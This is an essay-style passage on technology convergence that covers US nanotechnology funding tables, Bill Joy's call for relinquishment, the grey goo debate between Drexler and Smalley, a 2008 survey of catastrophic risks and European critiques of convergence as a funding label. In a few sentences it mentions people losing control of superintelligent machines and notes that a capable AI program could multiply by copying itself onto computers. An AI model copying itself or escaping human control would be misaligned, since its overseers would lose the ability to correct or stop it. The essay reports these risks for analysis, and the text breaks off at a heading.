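Annual spending grew from the $270 million that Arnall reported for 2000 to $2.25 billion by 2024. About 47 per cent went to basic research, 38 per cent to applications and 11 per cent to equipment and facilities. The rest was split between education and responsible development, which includes research on safety and social effects. Spending since 2001 comes to nearly $47 billion, including the president's request for 2026.

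This arrangement costs little to run and lets the National Institutes of Health pursue nanoscale drugs while the Department of Energy pursues better materials for reactors. But it combines disciplines less than the NBIC argument recommends, because each agency still pays for its own mission. The reported spending total also depends on what the agencies choose to count. NASA recently added work by its science directorate that it had not reported in earlier years. The Council's chart of past spending leaves out $2.9 billion in supplementary investments that the government's biomedical preparedness agency made in 2020, which is more than the initiative's entire 2024 budget.

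Supporters of coordination have just as much freedom in choosing which successes to cite. The National Science and Technology Council celebrates the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which Omar Yaghi and two others won for metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals that can trap gases or water. Several agencies in the initiative funded Yaghi, but chemists first discovered these materials in the late 1980s, more than a decade before the initiative began. The prize is therefore at best mixed evidence for what coordination adds.

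### Revolution, race, defence and human performance

Officials have justified this spending in similar terms for 25 years. The initiative's first budget document, in 2000, had the subtitle "Leading to the Next Industrial Revolution". The 2026 document still looks forward to "ongoing revolutions in technology and industry", a phrase that sets no deadline for them.

Competition between nations is at least as prominent. The Council links the initiative to the goal of "unrivalled American leadership in critical and emerging technologies", and the first of its five goals is for the United States to remain a world leader in the field. Politicians make similar arguments for other technologies. When a Senate committee approved a quantum research bill in 2026, its sponsor, Todd Young, said the country needed the talent to "outcompete China", according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Commerce Committee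 advances Young’s bipartisan quantum tech bill*.

The race between countries is a powerful argument for spending, but the country that pays for research first may not keep the benefits. Chipmakers print their most advanced circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. According to a Stanford University review, American national laboratories made major breakthroughs in the underlying laser technology in the 1990s, and the Dutch company ASML then obtained a licence without any objection from the US government. ASML is now the only company that can make the machines, and the regular model costs about $200 million. The research was in one sense a triumph for public funding, since it led to the chips on which modern AI runs, but it did less to give the United States a lasting advantage. The review's conclusion is that "winning isn't winning anymore", because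 countries now rarely keep a technological lead for long.

According to the same review, a country may lose the advantages of being first if it moves too slowly, but moving too quickly may provoke a backlash, as happened with genetically modified crops in Europe. The risk of a backlash gives even an ambitious government a reason to listen to the public early, which brings the review's argument closer to Parr's than the language of a race suggests.

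Military advantage has become more important to the initiative over time. The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, pays for research on "defense and dual-use capabilities". It spent less than $150 million on nanotechnology in 2016, and the request for 2026 was $394 million. The small-business projects it funded in 2023 include materials for cloaking combat vehicles and energy storage made from plant cellulose for missile defence.

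Human performance, the theme of the NBIC report's title, is the most personal of the four promises. Bainbridge and Roco wrote that people's "intellectual and social performance will be greatly enhanced" by portable information systems, treatments for disorders of the mind and a better understanding of the brain. They also hoped that all the peoples of the world would "achieve prosperity together". That hope is hard to reconcile with the aim of unrivalled American leadership. A programme can serve both aims for a while, since basic research helps everyone who reads it, but the two aims lead to different decisions about publishing results, licensing inventions and admitting foreign students.

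### RAND's forecast and the 2013 sequel

Before the NBIC workshop, *The Global Technology Revolution* (Anton, Silberglitt and Schneider, 2001) surveyed biotechnology, nanotechnology and materials together, along with their links to information technology. Anton and colleagues worked at RAND, a research institute, and wrote for the National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for the US government. The Council wanted to know what the world might look like in 2015.

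Both reports hold that the biggest effects come from combinations of technologies. *The Global Technology Revolution* begins by predicting that "multidisciplinary technology" would revolutionise social, economic, political and personal life by 2015. It is a forecast, while Roco and Bainbridge also proposed a programme. The report considers possible scientific advances, the applications these might allow, the barriers in the way and the global consequences. It treats some technologies as "wild cards" that would matter by 2015 only if researchers overcame the barriers in time. It also predicts that the revolution would differ between countries, depending on investment, public acceptance and disputes over matters such as privacy and bioethics.

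RAND did not include cognitive science among its main fields. No heading in the chapter on technology trends by Anton and colleagues mentions AI, and robots appear only in "Molecular Manufacturing and Nanorobots", next to the assembler's imagined products. The NBIC report thus added cognitive science to a list analysts had already drawn up, and made improving the mind the purpose of the whole effort.

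The forecasters were more fatalistic than the officials about whether governments could stop the technologies from arriving. Anton and colleagues wrote that there would be "no turning back", because some societies would adopt the technologies and globalisation would then change conditions for all the others. This is similar to the race argument but doesn't appeal to patriotism. On this view, a government can decide only how to adapt.

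In *Convergence of Knowledge, Technology and Society* (2013), Roco and Bainbridge, now writing with Bruce Tonn and George Whitesides, treated NBIC as only one of four platforms, the one that supplies basic tools. The other three were human-scale activities, Earth-scale systems and the institutions of society as a whole. They also described a cycle in which fields come together and then branch out into new uses and specialities.

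The wider scheme answers a fair criticism of the 2002 report, which dealt much more with improving individuals than with the institutions they live in. The cycle is also more realistic than a steady merger, because successful combinations often become disciplines of their own, as biochemistry did. But the theory becomes very hard to disprove, because fields that merge and fields that split both count as evidence for it. It also offers less guidance to a funding agency, since applicants can claim that almost any project connects some kind of knowledge with some part of society.

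### Which lists still name nanotechnology

Official and academic lists of important technologies have multiplied since then, and nanotechnology's place on them varies. The 2025 technology report from UNCTAD, the United Nations agency for trade and development, lists AI, robotics and nanotechnology separately among its 17 "frontier technologies". The Critical Technology Tracker of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), which compares countries by their output of influential research, also has an entry for nanoscale materials and manufacturing, but groups it with advanced materials rather than with AI.

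Stanford University's 2023 list of ten technologies included AI, robotics and materials science but had no heading for nanotechnology. The 2026 edition has separate chapters on neuroscience, semiconductors and space. The review still uses the word "convergence", but in a plainer sense than the NBIC report. Here it means that several technologies have matured enough for someone to build a useful product from them, which doesn't require a belief in the unity of nature.

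The lists differ partly because they serve different purposes. UNCTAD advises developing countries that want to know which markets are growing, so familiar commercial labels are useful to it. ASPI needs categories narrow enough for counting papers. Stanford's review is for American policymakers, who already treat semiconductors as a separate subject because of export controls and factory subsidies. Much of the nanotechnology that matters most to them is in chips, and they can discuss it without using the word "nanotechnology".

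American budget documents show the same change in emphasis. NSF presents AI and quantum information science as "frontier initiatives" in its 2027 budget request. The nanotechnology initiative now justifies itself largely by what it does for other fields, and its 2026 report argues that progress in AI, quantum technology and semiconductors depends on nanoscale research. Bainbridge and Roco made a similar claim in 2005, but they used it to put nanotechnology at the centre and even described much of biotechnology as a variant of it. Twenty years later, nanotechnology is still presented as a foundation, but attention has moved to the fields that depend on it. When Arnall was writing, AI was the technology that went unnoticed inside other products, and nanotechnology has since come closer to that position.

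### The initiative's budget and future

The 2026 budget request would have cut the initiative by almost a third. These are the figures from the National Science and Technology Council, in millions of dollars:

| Agency | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 764.9 | 761.7 | 459.0 |
| Department of Energy | 469.9 | 448.2 | 368.0 |
| National Science Foundation | 453.0 | 403.9 | 131.1 |
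| Department of War | 374.2 | 360.7 | 394.2 |
| NASA | 80.1 | 57.0 | 27.1 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 52.8 | 44.6 | 38.3 |
| All others | 53.4 | 46.3 | 31.4 |
| **Total** | **2,248.3** | **2,122.4** | **1,449.1** |

The proposed cuts would have fallen most heavily on NSF, the agency that did most to promote convergence, whose nanotechnology spending would have dropped by two-thirds. The Department of War was the only one of the six largest funders due for an increase, and its share of the total would have risen from 17 to 27 per cent.

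However, this request was already out of date when the Council published it in April 2026, because Congress had finished the year's spending bills at the end of January and had largely preserved research funding, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. The 2025 estimate of $2.12 billion, which reflects what Congress enacted for that year, is therefore a better guide to the initiative's size than the $1.45 billion request. The administration proposed similar cuts to science agencies for 2027. In early November 2026, the outgoing Congress had yet to make the spending decisions, according to *Science Policy Faces a Post-Election Shake-Up in Congress* (Vergano, 2026).

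The initiative's legal basis is less secure than its funding. Section 21 of Young's quantum research bill, before the U.S. Congress in 2026, would end the National Nanotechnology Program 180 days after becoming law and repeal the 2003 act's authorities. The bill would not abolish the research, and the White House science office would have to protect continuing projects, find new homes for the shared laboratories and arrange to transfer the coordinating office's grants, contracts and staff.

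The National Academies had suggested a milder change with a similar result. Their 2025 review recommended that Congress renew the programme as the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure" and focus it on maintaining and expanding shared equipment. Both proposals give priority to saving the laboratories, which fits the evidence for the NBIC argument, where the case for common tools was strongest. Unlike the Senate bill, the Academies' plan would keep an office and a name that researchers and critics could find in the budget.

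A House committee approved its own quantum bill on 29 April 2026, according to AIP's *National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill does not change the nanotechnology programme. Quantum Computing Report's *House Committee Passes Their Version of the U.S. National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization* explains that both chambers would have to agree on a single text before the president could sign it. Bills that have not become law lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

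## The view that the fields share a danger

Twenty months before the NBIC workshop, Bill Joy had argued in *Wired* that combining new technologies could end in human extinction. His essay carried weight partly because he was an insider, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces worries about runaway machines back to writers of the 1910s, but *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) notes that Joy introduced many watchdog groups to them.

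### Joy's argument

Joy wrote about genetic engineering, robotics (which for him included machine intelligence) and nanotechnology, by which he mainly meant Drexler's assemblers. His argument runs as follows:

1. All three can replicate. A bomb explodes once, but one robot, engineered microbe or assembler could turn into many.
2. Individuals and small groups will be able to use them. Nuclear weapons took rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas the new technologies would require only knowledge.
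3. An accident or attack could therefore spread far from where it began, and many more people would be able to cause one.
4. Defences would be at least as dangerous as the threat. Drexler had proposed a shield of protective nanomachines, a kind of immune system for the biosphere. Joy thought it might attack the biosphere itself.
5. The only realistic course is therefore "relinquishment", which means giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge.

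Joy took hope from the American decision to abandon biological weapons, and from the 1972 and 1993 treaties on biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that relinquishment would be harder to verify for technologies with so many commercial uses. Inspectors would need access to company secrets, and scientists would need the courage to report wrongdoing.

The biological weapons precedent is weaker than Joy allowed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly ran a large biological weapons programme for years. The weapons the United States gave up also had no commercial market, whereas Joy thought genetic engineering might soon provide treatments for most diseases.

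### What he took from Kurzweil and Drexler

Joy dated his alarm to a conversation in a hotel bar in autumn 1998. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was arguing that people would become robots or merge with them, and the philosopher John Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy had thought of such talk as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil, who gave him part of a book he was about to publish, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled Joy most was a quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. It described people who let machines make so many decisions that switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Joy found support for the passage in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries to outcompete humans for matter, energy and space.

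Neither scenario requires a machine that copies itself. People could come to depend on a fixed number of computers, and robots from ordinary factories could take over an economy. Joy's fear of AI was therefore only loosely connected with self-replication, which was supposed to unite his three technologies.

He took both the promise and the danger of assemblers from Drexler. *Engines of Creation* had already tied assemblers to AI. It argued that programs that could do engineering would speed up the design of assemblers, and that assemblers would build better computers for such programs. In a foreword reprinted in Drexler (2006), *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined intelligent machines made of trillions of nanoscopic processors.

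Joy's forecast relied on this link. Around 1990, physicists had persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, at least not soon. Then, in the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made of individual molecules were now practical. Joy concluded that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough for an intelligent robot, and that the breakthrough to assemblers was likely within 20 years. His fears about robots and nanotechnology therefore rested partly on the same news about circuits. Drexler's later account gives a reason to doubt that more powerful hardware would produce intelligence. Between 1986 and 2006, he wrote, computer power grew 10,000-fold, while big advances in machine intelligence "continued to await new ideas".

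### Grey goo

"Grey goo" is the popular name for a mass of runaway replicators that consume the living world to make more of themselves. In 1986 Drexler described tough artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. They could spread so fast because their number would double with each round of copying. If a replicator and all its descendants copied themselves every 1,000 seconds, there would be 2³⁶ of them, or about 69 billion, after ten hours.

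That calculation assumes the replicators never run short of anything. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, worked out what would limit them, including how fast they could disperse, their need for energy and particular chemical elements, and the resistance of ecosystems. He assumed that converting matter would take about 100 megajoules per kilogram, roughly twice the energy released by burning a kilogram of petrol. Most of that energy would end up as heat, so a fast outbreak would also be hot. These limits rule out unchecked doubling, but a slower outbreak could still be a disaster.

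### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought the scenario impossible because assemblers were impossible. He published two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. The first was that an assembler would have to hold several atoms at once to control a reaction, and its fingers, also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space. The second was that the fingers would be too sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger that held it and the finger could not release it.

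Drexler answered in an open letter, which Chemical & Engineering News printed with three further letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003). He wrote that he had never proposed fingers that handle single atoms. An assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours and need no separate support. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines of living cells, also work without fingers.

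Smalley replied to the comparison with enzymes that the known ones work in water, so an assembler that used them could not make anything chemically unstable in water. It could not produce steel, copper or crystalline silicon, and without those materials it could hardly make a radio or a laser. He asked what chemistry a dry equivalent would use, if Drexler had one in mind.

Drexler replied that he meant a factory without enzymes or swarms of roaming machines. Conveyors would bring molecules together in a chosen position, preventing most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules from meeting. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together produces a reaction, but objected that "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He expected very few reactions to work reliably.

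Drexler won the argument about fingers, since Smalley had attacked a design that Drexler did not defend. Smalley had the better case on chemistry, because the published exchange illustrates one proposed reaction, for depositing carbon, while a factory that could copy itself would need a great many. The New Atlantis (2004) held that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler in a dozen years, but surviving criticism does not show that a design can be built. The National Academies covered Drexler's proposal in their 2006 review of the national initiative, which Congress had requested. By Drexler's account, the committee found that quantities such as error rates and speed could be calculated but "not predicted with confidence", and called for experiments. Drexler welcomed this as an informed judgement at last, though it left open whether the proposal was feasible.

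Smalley also feared that talk of danger would reduce public support for nanotechnology. Drexler, by contrast, thought the potential for abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies imperative, and compared a failure to develop molecular manufacturing to "unilateral disarmament". Joy had concluded from Drexler's warnings that such research should be limited.

Even if Smalley had been completely right, Joy's case against genetic engineering would have stood, because living cells already copy themselves in water.

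### Why an accident is unlikely

A machine that can copy itself in a factory would need several more capabilities to survive outdoors. *Molecular Manufacturing* (Freitas, 2006) quotes a list by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology of five capabilities that grey goo would have to combine in one tiny package. It would have to move through the environment, protect itself with a shell, carry a full set of blueprints and the computers to read them, break down random chemicals into usable ones, and build new machines from the result. The fabricators in a nanofactory would have only the last of these capabilities, and would be inert if removed. The Center concluded that molecular manufacturing posed "absolutely no risk of creating gray goo by accident".

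The reasoning is sound, though "absolutely" is a strong word for a technology that nobody has built. Engineers would have to add each capability on purpose, at considerable cost, to a product that works better without it. The Center still worried that hobbyists might make and release goo out of malice, as some people do with computer viruses.

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, the Center's director of research, went further in the paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, arguing that useful molecular manufacturing needs no free-living replicators. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the grey goo scenario an "obsolete distraction" and wished he had chosen a less catchy name. He now described a desktop factory with a fan and rubber feet, no more mobile than a printer. He thought the chief danger was what people would choose to do with such machines amid economic and military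 competition. This answers Joy's concern about accidents but supports his concern about misuse, because a factory that makes weapons cheaply is dangerous even if it can't move.

Freitas used this distinction to propose a ban on replicators that forage for themselves, with lighter rules for safer systems, much as the law treats highway flares differently from plastic explosives. He opposed relinquishing the whole technology because he expected a total ban to fail and to hold back mainly the responsible groups that would otherwise develop defences. A ban on a type of device is easier to define than Joy's limits on knowledge, but it relies on detection and defences that would take significant effort to develop, and Joy had doubted that anyone could deploy them safely.

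### One word for several processes

Joy needed "self-replication" to mean much the same thing for genes, robots and molecules. The processes differ in what they require from outside and in how people could stop them:

| What makes the copies | What it needs | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Living organisms | Food and suitable conditions | Immunity, predators, lack of nutrients |
| Software | Computers that someone has already built, and electricity | Repairing security flaws, disconnecting machines |
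| Robots | Mines, chip plants, factories and power | Cutting off any essential supply |
| Nanofactories (hypothetical) | Prepared chemicals, power and instructions | Switching off the supply |
| Free-living assemblers (hypothetical) | Energy and materials from their surroundings | Scarce elements, heat limits, countermeasures |

Going from an intelligent robot to a robot species would be a very large step, though Joy called it "only a small step", because a robot that copied itself would need control of an industrial supply chain. Freitas and Merkle describe a modest version in which tiny robotic arms build more arms, so that their number grows exponentially, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on. Freitas and Merkle consider the system inherently safe because the parts, power and control signals all come from outside. Some engineers call this "exponential assembly" to avoid suggesting that the machines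 are alive.

The word also covers both exact copying and copying with changes. Living things mutate, and natural selection favours those that spread best, so an engineered microbe may drift away from its design. Software normally copies itself exactly, and Phoenix and Drexler pointed out that a nanofactory need not be able to mutate either.

Joy, who had spent 25 years working on computer networks, wrote that runaway copying of software could at worst disable a machine or take down a network. This understated the danger even in 2000, and does so more now that hospitals and power stations depend on networks. In 2017 the WannaCry worm spread between computers around the world and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. A capable AI program could multiply without a robot body if it had access to enough suitable computers. Joy's second premise fits AI only in part, because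 developing a leading model takes huge data centres, which small groups do not have, while copying the finished program takes few resources. A policy for AI therefore has to treat development and copying separately, and a warning about "replication" covers only copying.

### The 2008 survey

In July 2008 an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave its participants a chance to put numbers on these dangers. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked them to estimate the chance of various disasters before 2100. These are some of the median answers:

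| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19 per cent. Respondents rated nanotechnology weapons as likely as AI to cause extinction, and ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident, which fits Drexler's change of emphasis in 2004. Unusually, the figure for extinction from AI is the same as the figure for a billion deaths, so respondents seem to have thought that an AI disaster on that scale would probably leave no survivors.

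The estimates are better evidence of this group's views than of the risks themselves. People who attend a conference on global catastrophe are likely to take such dangers seriously, and the programme included a talk on molecular manufacturing, *Small Machines, Big Choices* by Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, which warned of an arms race leading to global war. Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey informal and did not state how many people answered. They left out blank responses, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. The participants also disagreed on a remedy. Some wanted governments to avoid funding nanotechnology and AI, while others wanted crash programmes to keep them in the right hands.

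The survey also covered only a small part of nanotechnology. *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, a book chapter from the same year, found that most nanoscale technologies posed no significant risk of global catastrophe and warned only about molecular manufacturing.

### How the two concerns diverged

Concern about assemblers has faded because the technology developed in a different direction. The statistician Cosma Shalizi was convinced by *Engines of Creation* when he read it around 1990, but by 2004 he no longer believed that such machines would arrive and transform the world. In July 2026 he added to his online notebook *Nanotechnology* that molecular technology has "very much not developed along Drexlerian lines". Even people whom Drexler inspired ended up using wet, random, chemical methods that are much closer to biology than to clockwork. Shalizi still thinks the idea was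 worth pursuing and expects powerful molecular technologies to come. This is one person's informed opinion, but it is consistent with the position Smalley took in 2003.

Concern about AI has moved from specialist conferences into politics. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not mention nanotechnology. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. This proposal is close to Joy's relinquishment, but it applies to one technology and includes conditions for lifting the ban. Its supporters worry mainly that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves. Joy had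 found the same fear in Kurzweil's book before he turned to self-replication.

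## The view that convergence is a political label

Roco and Bainbridge welcomed the combination of these fields and Joy feared it, but all three wrote as if it were already happening. Other writers, most of them in Europe, were more interested in who was using the word "convergence" and why. An expert group advising the European Commission argued that technologies converge only when someone chooses a goal for them, so society should choose that goal deliberately. More sceptical writers thought the word was mainly a way to raise money.

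### The European report of 2004

The Commission set up the group in December 2003, largely in reaction to the NBIC report. Its 25 members included physicists, economists, philosophers and the BT futurologist Ian Pearson. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann drafted the group's report, *Converging Technologies* (2004).

The group noticed that the titles of convergence programmes all named a goal, and that the goal came before the fields that might serve it. The American programme was for "improving human performance" and listed four fields. A Canadian study was for health, food and ecosystems, and added ecological science to the list. A Norwegian researcher suggested converging technologies for waters where salmon thrive, which would need salmon genomics and economics but no nanotechnology. The group therefore defined converging technologies as technologies and bodies of knowledge that "enable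 each other in the pursuit of a common goal".

The first half of this definition is the familiar idea that fields supply one another with tools. The new part is the common goal. It makes NBIC one agenda among many, and a different goal would need a different list of fields.

The definition also makes the political conclusion true by stipulation. Biochemistry, which Nordmann lists as a case of convergence in the ordinary, looser sense, had no government programme to set its goal. So the definition can't show that fields need an agenda to merge. It applies better to funding programmes, which always have a purpose, even if nobody has debated it.

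The group called its alternative "converging technologies for the European knowledge society", or CTEKS. It was a procedure for choosing goals, in which Europe would pick several problems and assemble a different set of fields for each. The group's three examples were natural language processing, obesity treatment, and buildings that generate energy and recycle waste. To find subjects that would remain important whatever happened, the group wrote four scenarios for Europe in 2020. Health, education, communications, energy and the environment mattered in all four, but the group expected more public dispute about the last two.

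The group preferred "engineering for the mind" to "engineering of the mind" as an approach to human enhancement, meaning that it favoured better tools for thinking over implants that alter the brain. It illustrated the choice with a short science fiction story in which brain implants that give instant access to information go on sale, but 5 per cent of them never work and a few users go mad. A voice-controlled wristband already offers the same services, so the implants fail commercially. The story is a fair challenge to the assumption that people will adopt an enhancement as soon as it is possible.

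The sixteen recommendations included:

- an office to run workshops and conferences at which researchers and others would propose goals and draft calls for funding
- a permanent observatory to study the social effects of the research while it was going on
- European design standards, under which people should, for example, be able to detect hidden technology and opt out of it
- social scientists working alongside the engineers
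- a strict line between European research and military ambitions
- teaching about converging technologies in schools and universities.

The European plan was much more ambitious than Parr's citizens' jury, but it involved ordinary citizens later. "Selected researchers" would brainstorm the first goals, and wider groups would join afterwards. Parr wanted citizens to help set priorities, but under the European plan a list might already have been drawn up before they joined. The plan's proposal to compare every high-tech solution with low-tech and no-tech ones, including legislation, was a more useful safeguard. For example, one idea for treating obesity was to put nanoscale tags on food, and comparing this with a change in food law might have quickly ruled it out.

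Language processing has since advanced enormously, but by a different route. Companies trained neural networks on vast amounts of text, using little of the linguistics and social science on the group's list. A publicly chosen goal was evidently not necessary for the technology to be developed, though such a goal might still have affected who controls it.

### How far the Commission followed

The Commission took up the funding proposals more readily than the safeguards. *The opportunities and challenges of converging technologies*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes an October 2005 workshop for members of the European Parliament. Elie Faroult, a Commission official who had worked with the group, said a first call for projects had gone out under the nanotechnology budget and two other programmes were already funding such work. He also supported the teaching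 proposal, but nobody had a clear idea of how to carry it out. CORDIS reports no promise of an observatory or design standards.

At the launch of Nordmann's report in September 2004, Commission officials said they were already funding much research that could go under the CTEKS heading, according to Coenen, Rader and Fleischer in *Of Visions, Dreams and Nightmares*. Nordmann's report had warned that anyone can produce figures for converging research by "creative key wording and re-labelling of ongoing research". It also acknowledges that no CTEKS research community existed and that none would until someone set a goal and funded it.

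The Commission also funded a follow-up project, CONTECS, which ran from 2006 to 2008 and planned research on convergence for the social sciences and humanities. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* says people came to see CTEKS as the official European approach. Meanwhile, several Commission staff were promoting ideas about convergence that had little to do with CTEKS. The European label had therefore begun to cover different things, as the American one did.

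### A device for raising money

CONTECS also examined the origin of the American label. Andler, Barthelmé and colleagues (2008), in *Converging Technologies and their impact on the Social Sciences and Humanities*, concluded that officials seemed to have conceived NBIC "largely as a successor to the nanotechnology program", to keep the funding coming. Their American interviewees did not take the grander visions at face value. Scientists in the relevant fields did not use the term "converging technologies", and some had never heard of it. Others paid lip service to the visions to get grants.

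This is good evidence that the term came from research policy rather than laboratories, but weaker evidence about motives, because officials may believe in what they promote. Coenen and colleagues judged in 2004 that the American organisers seemed to take their visions seriously, including a "predictive science of societal behaviour" that would let the authorities prevent harmful conduct. The critics were also a small circle. Daniel Andler had sat on the European expert group and Christopher Coenen worked on CONTECS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected critics would be.

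Coenen also wrote a 266-page study of the subject for the German parliament's technology assessment office. In his own summary, *The debate about converging technologies* (Coenen, 2008), he calls convergence an umbrella term for both predictions and demands. The predictions range from closer cooperation between fields to a complete merger, and the demands are for governments to pay for research where the fields overlap. Combining the two helps people who want grants, because funding a merger looks prudent if the fields are going to merge anyway. The funding also makes the prediction more likely to come true.

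Coenen also points out that the NBIC initiative was unofficial, although many people took it for government policy. The mistake probably helped the label spread. European and Canadian officials were responding to what they thought a powerful competitor was doing, and their programmes then made convergence look like a worldwide movement.

An umbrella term has to be broad to attract many supporters, and the NBIC report was very broad. The New Atlantis' *Carried Away with Convergence* (2003) described the report as a collection of "various and unrelated statements" and noted that its topics ranged from war-fighting systems to cosmetics that change colour with the wearer's mood.

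The term "nanotechnology" has a similar history. According to *The Ennobling Unity of Science and Technology* in the journal Minerva, scientists at the US Department of Energy in the 1990s treated it as one of several equally valid names they might use to recast materials science. The materials scientist Rustum Roy called such a field a "halo regime", meaning that a glamorous name helps sell research to the people who control budgets. Businesses wanted the glamour too. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* in The New Atlantis noted that "nano" had become a buzzword even on products that had nothing to do with nanotechnology.

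### What the "ology" cost

A label can bring in money, but Hilary Sutcliffe, who had worked with the World Economic Forum's council on nanotechnology, thought that it also misdirected the people who were supposed to look for dangers. In the World Economic Forum's *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017), she quotes a Greenpeace campaigner who wished his side had worried less about the "ology" and more about working out which things were really dangerous. He said, "We probably lost ten years because of this."

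Sutcliffe argues that regulators have to start early, when they have little information beyond what scientists and companies promise. Those promises are made under a brand name, so regulators end up assessing the brand. Her example is the 100-nanometre limit, which she calls a "remarkably poor predictor" of risk.

The relationship between size and surface area supports her, because a particle's surface area per unit of volume changes smoothly with its diameter. A particle 110 nanometres across is outside the limit but has only about 9 per cent less surface for its volume than one of 100 nanometres, which is within it. A 10-nanometre particle is also within the limit and has ten times as much surface for its volume as the 100-nanometre one. Two particles on opposite sides of the limit can therefore be more alike than two within it. A limit based on size also doesn't account for what a particle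 is made of, whether it dissolves or whether it can come loose. Carbon nanotubes, for example, are compared to asbestos because of their length and durability, which the limit doesn't measure.

The campaigner's ten years are one unnamed person's impression, and Greenpeace did not spend all of them on the "ology". Its call for a moratorium in October 2003 was about particles escaping into the environment. The label had some value for critics too, since it gave them a budget to examine. But a budget heading can be useful to a campaigner even if it is useless to a toxicologist, and Sutcliffe's complaint is that people used one category for both jobs. (Her article promotes lessons for the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", which is an even larger umbrella.)

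### Nordmann's "if and then"

Sutcliffe also wondered whether people were wasting time on "the ethics of science fiction". Nordmann had made the full argument ten years earlier. His target in *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) was the ethical debate about technologies that nobody had built, above all those meant to free people from their physical and mental limits. He thought much of it relied on a trick, which works like this in the case of life extension:

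1. A writer describes something that might become possible. Suppose that people could stop ageing.
2. The writer adds a consequence. If they could, then withholding the treatment might amount to murder.
3. The consequence seems to need attention now, because a society that had not discussed it would be unprepared.
4. The "if" disappears. Anyone who doubts that the research will succeed now seems to be an accomplice in the deaths of the old.

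Nordmann objects to the fourth step, where "an imagined future overwhelms the present", but not to the second, which is a legitimate conditional.

Writers can lose the "if" in several ways. One is to extend a trend. In 2002, paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain interface, and four years later they could send 40. The draft minutes of one workshop projected that the interface might match the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that spelling out words by concentrating hard was not an early stage of transmitting thoughts. (Implants did allow a few paralysed people to speak through a computer, but only after 2020, and the computer decoded the mouth movements they were trying to make.) Another is to reverse the burden of proof, so that sceptics have to show why something will not happen.

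He gives three reasons for refusing to go along with this. First, foresight that depends on credulity doesn't deserve to be taken seriously. Second, ethical concern is a "scarce resource", and using it on imaginary problems leaves less for real ones. Third, people can't sensibly judge a future in which they have become different beings, because their standards come from the lives they have now. He contrasts this with global warming, where the public first asked whether the trend was real and then what to do about it.

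Nordmann would examine the visions, which people use now to raise money and change minds. He would also give more attention to existing technologies, such as electrodes in the brain that control tremors and can alter a patient's mood. His own group had not always kept to this standard. Its 2004 report says "this much is for sure" before predicting that convergent technologies will shape daily life in Europe.

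The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied that speculation was a distraction from the real issue, which is how much good or harm is at stake. She thought an unlikely event can be worth preparing for if it would be bad enough. Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning supports her, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would kill a million people has the same expected death toll as the certain loss of a thousand. She also thought that a ban on speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance until it was too late to help.

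Her reply works best when someone can estimate the probability. If nobody can, a terrible enough story will outweigh every ordinary problem, however poor the story's evidence. It also matters whether thinking about the danger early would make any difference.

Others take positions in between. Grunwald, in *Explorative Nanophilosophy*, accepts speculation about future technologies as long as people are clear about how little they know, but classes it as exploratory philosophy, not applied ethics. Nordmann might agree, since he doesn't object to thought experiments that nobody mistakes for forecasts. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, a 2011 paper that draws mainly on computing, sees a more practical role for speculation, which can bring out values and questions that people would otherwise miss.

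### Two cases

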